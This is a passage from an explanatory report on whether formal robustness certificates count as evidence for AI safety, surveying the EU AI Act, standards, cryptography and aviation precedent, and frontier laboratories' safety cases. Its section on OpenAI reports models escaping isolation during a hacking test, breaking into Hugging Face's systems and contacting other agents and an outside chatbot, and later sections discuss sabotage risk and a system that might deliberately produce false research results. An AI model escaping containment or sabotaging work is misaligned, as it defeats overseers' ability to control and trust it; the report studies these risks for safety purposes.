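Specification errors are harder to remove, because a checker accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement. They are also common. Rushby reports that when researchers ran automated checks on specifications written without such tools, most contained flaws. He recommends challenging a specification by trying to prove results that ought to follow from it. Such a challenge would have exposed the faulty expansion formula in libcrux's specification. An AI system could try hundreds of these challenges overnight, but people would still have to judge which results ought to follow. This method can't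 settle whether the sign reader's answers are correct, because nobody can write a specification that covers every picture of a stop sign.

Automating proofs may also remove one of their benefits. Murray and van Oorschot cite the view that verified software is more reliable mainly because writing a proof forces people to understand the system thoroughly. If an AI system writes the proof, the developers may get the theorem without that understanding. They could recover some of it by studying where the AI got stuck and which assumptions it had to add.

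### What a submitted certificate should state

Murray and van Oorschot ask how developers could label verified software so that users understand the fine print. Taken together, their advice, the guidance on safety cases and the failures in earlier sections suggest that a developer who submits robustness certificates should state:

- the exact property proved, including the distance measure and radius, with examples of changes that the certificate covers and changes that it does not;
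- the exact model and build, including the number format, hardware, software libraries and batch size, and whether the product runs the smoothed classifier or the original one;
- the verifier, its version and the method used, whether the result is a proof or a statistical estimate, the error rate, and whether a separate program checked the proof;
- how the developer chose the test inputs, and how many of them were certified with the right label, certified with the wrong label, shown to be vulnerable or left unresolved;
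- every assumption about the product, the attacker and the world, with the evidence for each and the name of whoever checked it;
- what the developer changed to make certification possible, and how much accuracy this cost;
- the defeaters that people inside and outside the company found, the answers to them, and the doubts that remain;
- which changes to the product or its surroundings would make the certificate invalid, and who watches for them.

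Haddon-Cave wants safety documents to be succinct and easy to understand, so the statement should be a page or two long, with the individual certificates in a separate file. The open doubts should come near the top.

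## What do regulators and AI laboratories accept as evidence now?

No major AI law requires a robustness certificate, and the leading AI laboratories base their published safety arguments on other evidence, mostly tests and monitoring. Proofs have a longer official history in cryptography and aviation, where authorities accept them as evidence on particular questions but still want tests or public scrutiny for the rest.

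### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, which include some medical devices and systems that identify people by their faces, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The full text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page does not mention proofs or formal verification, so a developer may offer a robustness certificate but does not have to.

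In the Act, "certificate" means a document from a notified body, an organisation with official authority to check products. A robustness certificate is not a certificate in this sense.

Article 15 also separates two things that machine-learning researchers often both call robustness. Its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, while adversarial examples appear in the next paragraph, on cybersecurity. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) try to connect the legal terms with the research. They distinguish adversarial robustness from natural robustness, which they say often concerns data that differ from the training data, with no attacker involved. A robustness certificate covers any change within its radius, whatever the cause, but its main use under the Act would be as evidence of cybersecurity.

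The cybersecurity paragraph requires, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks. A certificate is evidence only of prevention. A developer who instead detects suspicious inputs and hands them to a person could comply without any proof about the model.

Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems under the product laws in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus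 on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus did not change the requirement.

The road-sign reader is a special case, because EU vehicle-approval law is in Section B of Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that systems under Section B are not directly subject to the Act for most purposes. The laws in that section will incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course". Until then, a carmaker cannot know what evidence about adversarial examples those laws will require.

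### Where a certificate could count under the Act

Article 9 requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have set beforehand. Certified accuracy at a stated radius could be such a metric. So could the share of pictures certified against a sticker, which was 60.0% for the networks for German road signs that Saxena and colleagues retrained. A developer with that figure would pass a threshold of 55% but fail one of 90%. The threshold has to suit the system's intended purpose, but the Act gives no number.

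Training a model to be certifiable could also make it harder to comply with Article 15, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy as well as robustness. On CIFAR-10, the network trained for certification at 8/255 was far less accurate on unaltered images than the best attack-tested model. A developer who gave up that much accuracy for a proof would struggle to argue that the remaining accuracy was appropriate.

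A certificate would probably be most useful under Article 13, which requires instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity the developer has tested and validated, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. A developer who put a certified radius in the instructions would also have to disclose that a sticker can defeat the system, if that was foreseeable.

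Outsiders might never examine the certificate, though. The Omnibus clarifies that a product does not need a check by a notified body just because it contains a high-risk AI system. Where the law covering the product allows it, the manufacturer can rely on harmonised standards, European technical standards that give a presumption of compliance. Authorities can still request the evidence later, and the developer must keep the technical documentation for ten years.

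A provider may be able to satisfy the cybersecurity requirement without mentioning adversarial examples. The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate EU law on the security of products that contain software. A high-risk AI system that meets that law's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as the product's declaration of conformity covers that part. Whether this route works will depend largely on how specific those declarations have to be.

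Current practical advice is about tests. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from a German research institute, has a yes-or-no item on whether the developer has completed and recorded robustness test reports, so a weak test would get the same "yes" as a demanding one.

### Standards for robustness

Harmonised standards will probably influence the use of certificates more than the wording of Article 15 will, because most developers will follow the standards. Developers will have a reason to produce a formal proof if a standard accepts it in place of some tests, but if the standard lists only tests, a certificate will be extra work with no legal benefit.

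The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one standard on accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) and another on the cybersecurity of AI systems (prEN 18282). The work is late, and the European Parliament and Council give the delay as one reason for the Omnibus. Where standards do not cover a requirement, Article 17 requires developers to document the other means they will use to meet it, which could include a certificate.

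The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. The developer defines a domain, the set of inputs the claim covers, and then tries to prove a property over it, such as stability of the output. The standard is voluntary and gives developers a recognised way to produce a certificate, but they cannot use it to determine which domain real attackers will stay inside.

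NIST discusses certified defences in AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, last revised in 2025. It names adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the defences against adversarial examples that have held up best. It also warns that they reduce accuracy and require more computation, and that formal verification scales poorly. The document is non-binding guidance. It groups adversarial training, which provides no proof of robustness, with two methods that do, and this fairly reflects the results on CIFAR-10.

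### Rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Those who sign its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, agree to run state-of-the-art evaluations, such as benchmarks, attempts to break the safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. They must also explain in writing why the remaining risk is acceptable. The code does not require a formal proof. Nobody can certify a leading model against jailbreaks, so requiring such a proof would in effect ban these models.

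A new EU rule sets a standard of evidence for resistance to misuse. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited certain systems that can generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A developer whose system isn't intended for this can avoid the ban by having reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to the European Parliament and Council, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output, including when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. Examples include refusal training, filters and abuse detection. The word "demonstrably" allows for a proof, but tests can also meet the standard because "sufficiently reduce" is statistical.

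California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves even more to the developer. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state. According to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the law relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence because they have much of the expertise, while public bodies get powers to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks. A company could include a robustness certificate in its evidence, but the law neither requires one nor gives it special weight.

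| Rule or guidance | Status in December 2026 | Formal certificate |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but applies only from December 2027 or August 2028 | Allowed, not mentioned |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary way to show compliance | Not required |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Allowed, not mentioned |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Voluntary standard | Describes how to produce one |
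| NIST AI 100-2 | Guidance | Discussed as one defence among several |

### How NIST weighed security proofs

Regulators deciding how much weight to give a certificate can look at how NIST treated security proofs when it chose post-quantum algorithms. In 2016, NIST invited cryptographers to submit encryption and signature schemes designed to withstand quantum computers. It did not require a proof of security but said it would consider one if available. It was much stricter about security definitions. For example, general-purpose encryption schemes had to aim to resist attackers who can get other messages of their choice decrypted, a kind of attack that breaks Rabin's 1979 scheme.

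NIST then gave anyone who wanted to attack the candidates several years to do so. In July 2022 it kept the scheme SIKE for another round of study. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that recovered a key for SIKE's smallest parameters in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE's security proof assumed that a certain problem about elliptic curves was hard. The attack solved that problem, so the proof, though still correct, no longer gave anyone a reason to use the scheme.

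Formal arguments did help in close decisions. NIST found the mathematical problem behind Kyber, which became ML-KEM, slightly more convincing than the problems behind its nearest rivals. In 2025 it chose HQC as a backup scheme over BIKE, even though BIKE's keys and encrypted messages are smaller. Both schemes occasionally fail to decrypt a valid message, and an attacker may be able to learn the secret key from such failures. NIST had more confidence in the HQC team's analysis of how rare these failures are. That analysis covered one narrow property, but the security argument for the whole scheme depended on it.

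NIST therefore treated a proof as one consideration among several, and gave it weight only as far as people trusted its assumptions. A certified sign reader could be put through a similar public trial, with anyone allowed to try to fool it by any physical means. The results would show whether the attacks the certificate doesn't cover matter.

### What a security product's certificate attests

After NIST standardises an algorithm, companies build it into products. US federal agencies can generally buy only products whose cryptographic modules have a certificate under the standard FIPS 140-3. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart review the results. The certificate applies to a named version of the module in the environments where the laboratory tested it. It confirms that the module meets the standard's requirements, but according to the standard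 itself, meeting them does not ensure that a module is secure.

An episode under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, illustrates the gap. In 2013 OpenSSL's developers disclosed that a bug made a random number generator in their validated module crash or stall whenever a program used it. The module had passed its tests anyway. The generator was Dual EC, which NIST withdrew the next year after evidence that it might contain a deliberate backdoor. A correct implementation would therefore have been worse for users than the broken one, and they could not have learned this from the certificate.

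Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, rewards proofs. To reach the highest of its seven assurance levels, a developer has to describe the design mathematically and prove that it matches a formal security policy. The level indicates how thoroughly evaluators examined the claims made for a product, not how ambitious those claims were. Developers choose the claims, sometimes from published requirements for that type of product. Microsoft's Windows 2000 reached level 4 in 2002 against requirements that assumed a well-managed organisation whose users are not hostile, and connecting it to the internet violated those assumptions.

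A weak threat model limits what even the most rigorous evaluation can establish, much as a small radius limits a robustness certificate. Evaluations can also miss flaws within their scope. In 2024 Thomas Roche showed that an attacker with physical access to a device could extract secret signing keys from its Infineon chip by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at high assurance levels.

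### How aviation credits proofs

Aviation has the most precise rules on what a proof can replace. Airliner software usually has to meet DO-178C, a standard with dozens of separate objectives, such as showing that the code meets its detailed requirements. A 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets developers meet some of these objectives by formal proof instead of testing. By then, Airbus had already replaced tests of individual routines with proofs for some of its software.

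The credit comes with conditions:

- The method must be sound.
- The developer has to describe and justify every assumption in the analysis.
- Where proofs replace tests, the developer has to show by other means that the requirements are complete and that the code contains nothing unintended.
- Some tests on the real computer are still necessary, because a proof about a program relies on a model of the machine that runs it.

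Most robustness verifiers would struggle to meet the soundness condition, judging by the 2026 competition and the doctored networks that Szász and colleagues built. The last condition addresses the same problem by requiring developers to test on the aircraft's own computer, where they might notice if the network behaves differently.

Another limit of DO-333 for neural networks is that it gives credit for proving that code meets its requirements, which engineers must first write down. They can do this for a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, but not for a network that has to recognise a runway in camera images.

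The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has tried to fill this gap. Its 2024 guidance covers machine-learning systems that assist or work alongside people, but not fully autonomous ones. Under the guidance, developers should define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the trained model is stable under small changes to its input, and check how it behaves in unusual conditions. Formal methods are one way to do this. EASA had already tried them in a 2023 study with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, on a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. The guidance officially accepts a robustness certificate as evidence of stability, but not as evidence that the operating conditions are the right ones, which is a separate objective.

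### What OpenAI's safety arguments rest on

OpenAI now argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

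OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the protections such a case would rely on: alignment (training the model to behave as its developers intend), isolation, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. A Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that the balance between them shifts as a model moves towards release. A safety review of both the model and its safeguards comes before each move.

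| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring | OpenAI's strongest models try to break out; monitors watch everything the models produce |
| Internal use | Real work by staff, with access to the internet and source code | Alignment, filters and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easy the model is to monitor; replays of past coding work |
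| Public release | Use by customers | Alignment, filters and later investigation | Further evaluations and automated attacks; outside tests of the most capable models |

All of this evidence comes from tests and observation, and none of it is a robustness certificate. OpenAI says it relies on isolation during research because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.

The isolation has also failed. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. They used an internal service for distributing software packages to reach the internet and to leave messages for other agents with which they should have been unable to communicate. On 20 September, another model in training reached an outside chatbot through the domain name system, which translates internet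 names into addresses.

Isolation software is ordinary software, so it is a more promising subject for proofs than the model. But both escapes went through supporting services that the models were allowed to use for other purposes. A proof that the sandbox confined a model to its permitted services could have been correct both times. To rule out the escapes, the proof would also have had to cover what those services could do, which is again the problem of the verification boundary.

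OpenAI's most exact published claim is that a central system called Control Room can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. The delay comes from stored permissions that take time to expire, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the company is trying to reduce it to zero. In the September case, the monitoring system noticed the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. Even a rigorous proof of the 35-second limit would have made little difference, because the limit applies only after someone gives the order.

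Success in a fair test is enough to establish that a model can do something. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded from evaluations that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, meaning that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Failure is much weaker evidence that a model can't do something, because a better prompt or better tools might have brought the ability out. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared several developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they include a commitment to evaluate models in ways that do not underestimate their abilities. The policies also state conditions for halting development and include commitments to internal and external oversight.

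OpenAI has also begun to let outsiders check its evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They work on site, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Safety engineers worry about confirmation bias, and this arrangement addresses it better than another internal test would, although OpenAI still decides who gets access.

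OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains the company's practices for legal purposes, and OpenAI wrote it with SB 53 and the EU code of practice in mind. The framework draws on risk-management standards such as ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. A company can fully comply with such a standard without proving anything about a particular model.

### Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

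Anthropic published a pilot risk report in 2025 on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the work of the people using it. Anthropic judged the risk of such sabotage contributing to a catastrophe to be very low, though not negligible, because tests had not found consistent dangerous goals, the model seemed poor at hiding complicated plans, and monitoring and ordinary working practices limited what it could do unnoticed. METR reviewed the report. The evidence did not include a robustness certificate, which would probably not have helped, since the concern was the model's own behaviour rather than someone tampering with its input.

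The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has done much of the public work on how to write safety cases for them. In 2024 it published a template for "inability" arguments, in which a developer argues that a model is safe because it lacks a particular dangerous capability. The evidence comes from evaluations, so the case depends on whether the testers tried hard enough to elicit that capability.

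A 2025 sketch from the institute gives theory a larger role. It is about an AI system that does safety research and might deliberately produce false results. The developer trains it through debate, in which two copies of the model argue and a judge rewards the better argument. The safety case makes four claims:

1. The system has become good at the debate game.
2. A system that is good at the game is mostly honest.
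3. It will not become much less honest once people start using it.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

A theorem could support the second claim, and researchers have proved results about idealized versions of debate. The first claim requires measurements of training, and the others require evidence about how people use the system and how its behaviour changes over time. The institute presented the case as a research agenda because much of that evidence does not exist yet.

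The AI Security Institute writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to work out good practice with developers first, which could later inform formal standards. It is not trying to mandate requirements for them.

### Whether reviewers should demand proofs

Showing that an AI system cannot fail requires stronger evidence than tests can provide. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, an undated online essay, describes a charity whose AI agent can read donors' records and send emails. Suppose 10,000 tests produce no leak of confidential information. The charity could say that it saw no leak in those tests, that the agent passed its evaluation, that the agent will not leak in use, or that it cannot leak. Each statement needs more evidence than the one before, but people often move from "did not" to "cannot" without noticing.

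If the tests are a fair random sample of real use, 10,000 clean results are enough for 95% confidence that the agent leaks less than about three times in 10,000 uses. Over a million uses, that still allows up to about 300 leaks. The figure does not apply if someone is trying to extract the information, because the tests are then no longer a fair sample. To claim that the agent cannot leak a record, the charity would need something like a proof that the software never gives the agent access to that record.

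The main objection to regulators requiring proofs for the most serious risks is that developers would concentrate on properties that are easy to prove. Suppose two carmakers have the same budget. One certifies its sign reader against changes of a single brightness step, and the other spends a year sticking things on road signs and fixing the failures this reveals. Under a rule that required proofs, the first car would pass and the second would fail, although the second is probably safer. The Windows 2000 evaluation suggests that this worry is realistic, since the product earned a respectable grade against a threat that many of its users did not face.

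Tests have a similar weakness, because requiring benchmark scores encourages developers to improve whatever the benchmark measures. But a poor benchmark is easier to criticise than a theorem. Anyone can look at the test pictures and notice that none has a sticker, whereas the limits of a theorem may be hidden in a definition that few people read. The word "proved" also makes it socially harder to object, as Koblitz and Menezes complained about cryptography.

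Supporters of a requirement could answer that it would improve certified training, which takes a lot of compute and produces inaccurate models partly because nobody has had to use it in a product. This may be right, but a legal requirement is a risky way to find out. Singer and colleagues warn that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, while governments that wait may leave society exposed. A law written around Euclidean distance would be an example of the first mistake, because researchers already know that it is a poor measure of the changes stickers make to an image, and a law is slower to change than a research benchmark.

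The objection is much weaker against optional credit, such as NIST and the aviation authorities give. Under DO-333, a developer who proves a minor property gets credit for it but must still meet every other objective. The carmaker with the single-step certificate would therefore gain very little from it, and the carmaker with the stickers would not be penalized for having no proof. Optional credit works only if the list of objectives is good. Aviation authorities compiled theirs over decades of experience with aircraft software, and nobody has a comparable list for language models.

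It also requires reviewers who can read a formal claim. OpenAI supports two relevant California bills, SB 813 on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. Since even experts struggled with seL4's main theorem, an auditor with a few days for a whole safety case will need specialist help or a much clearer statement of what the developer has proved.
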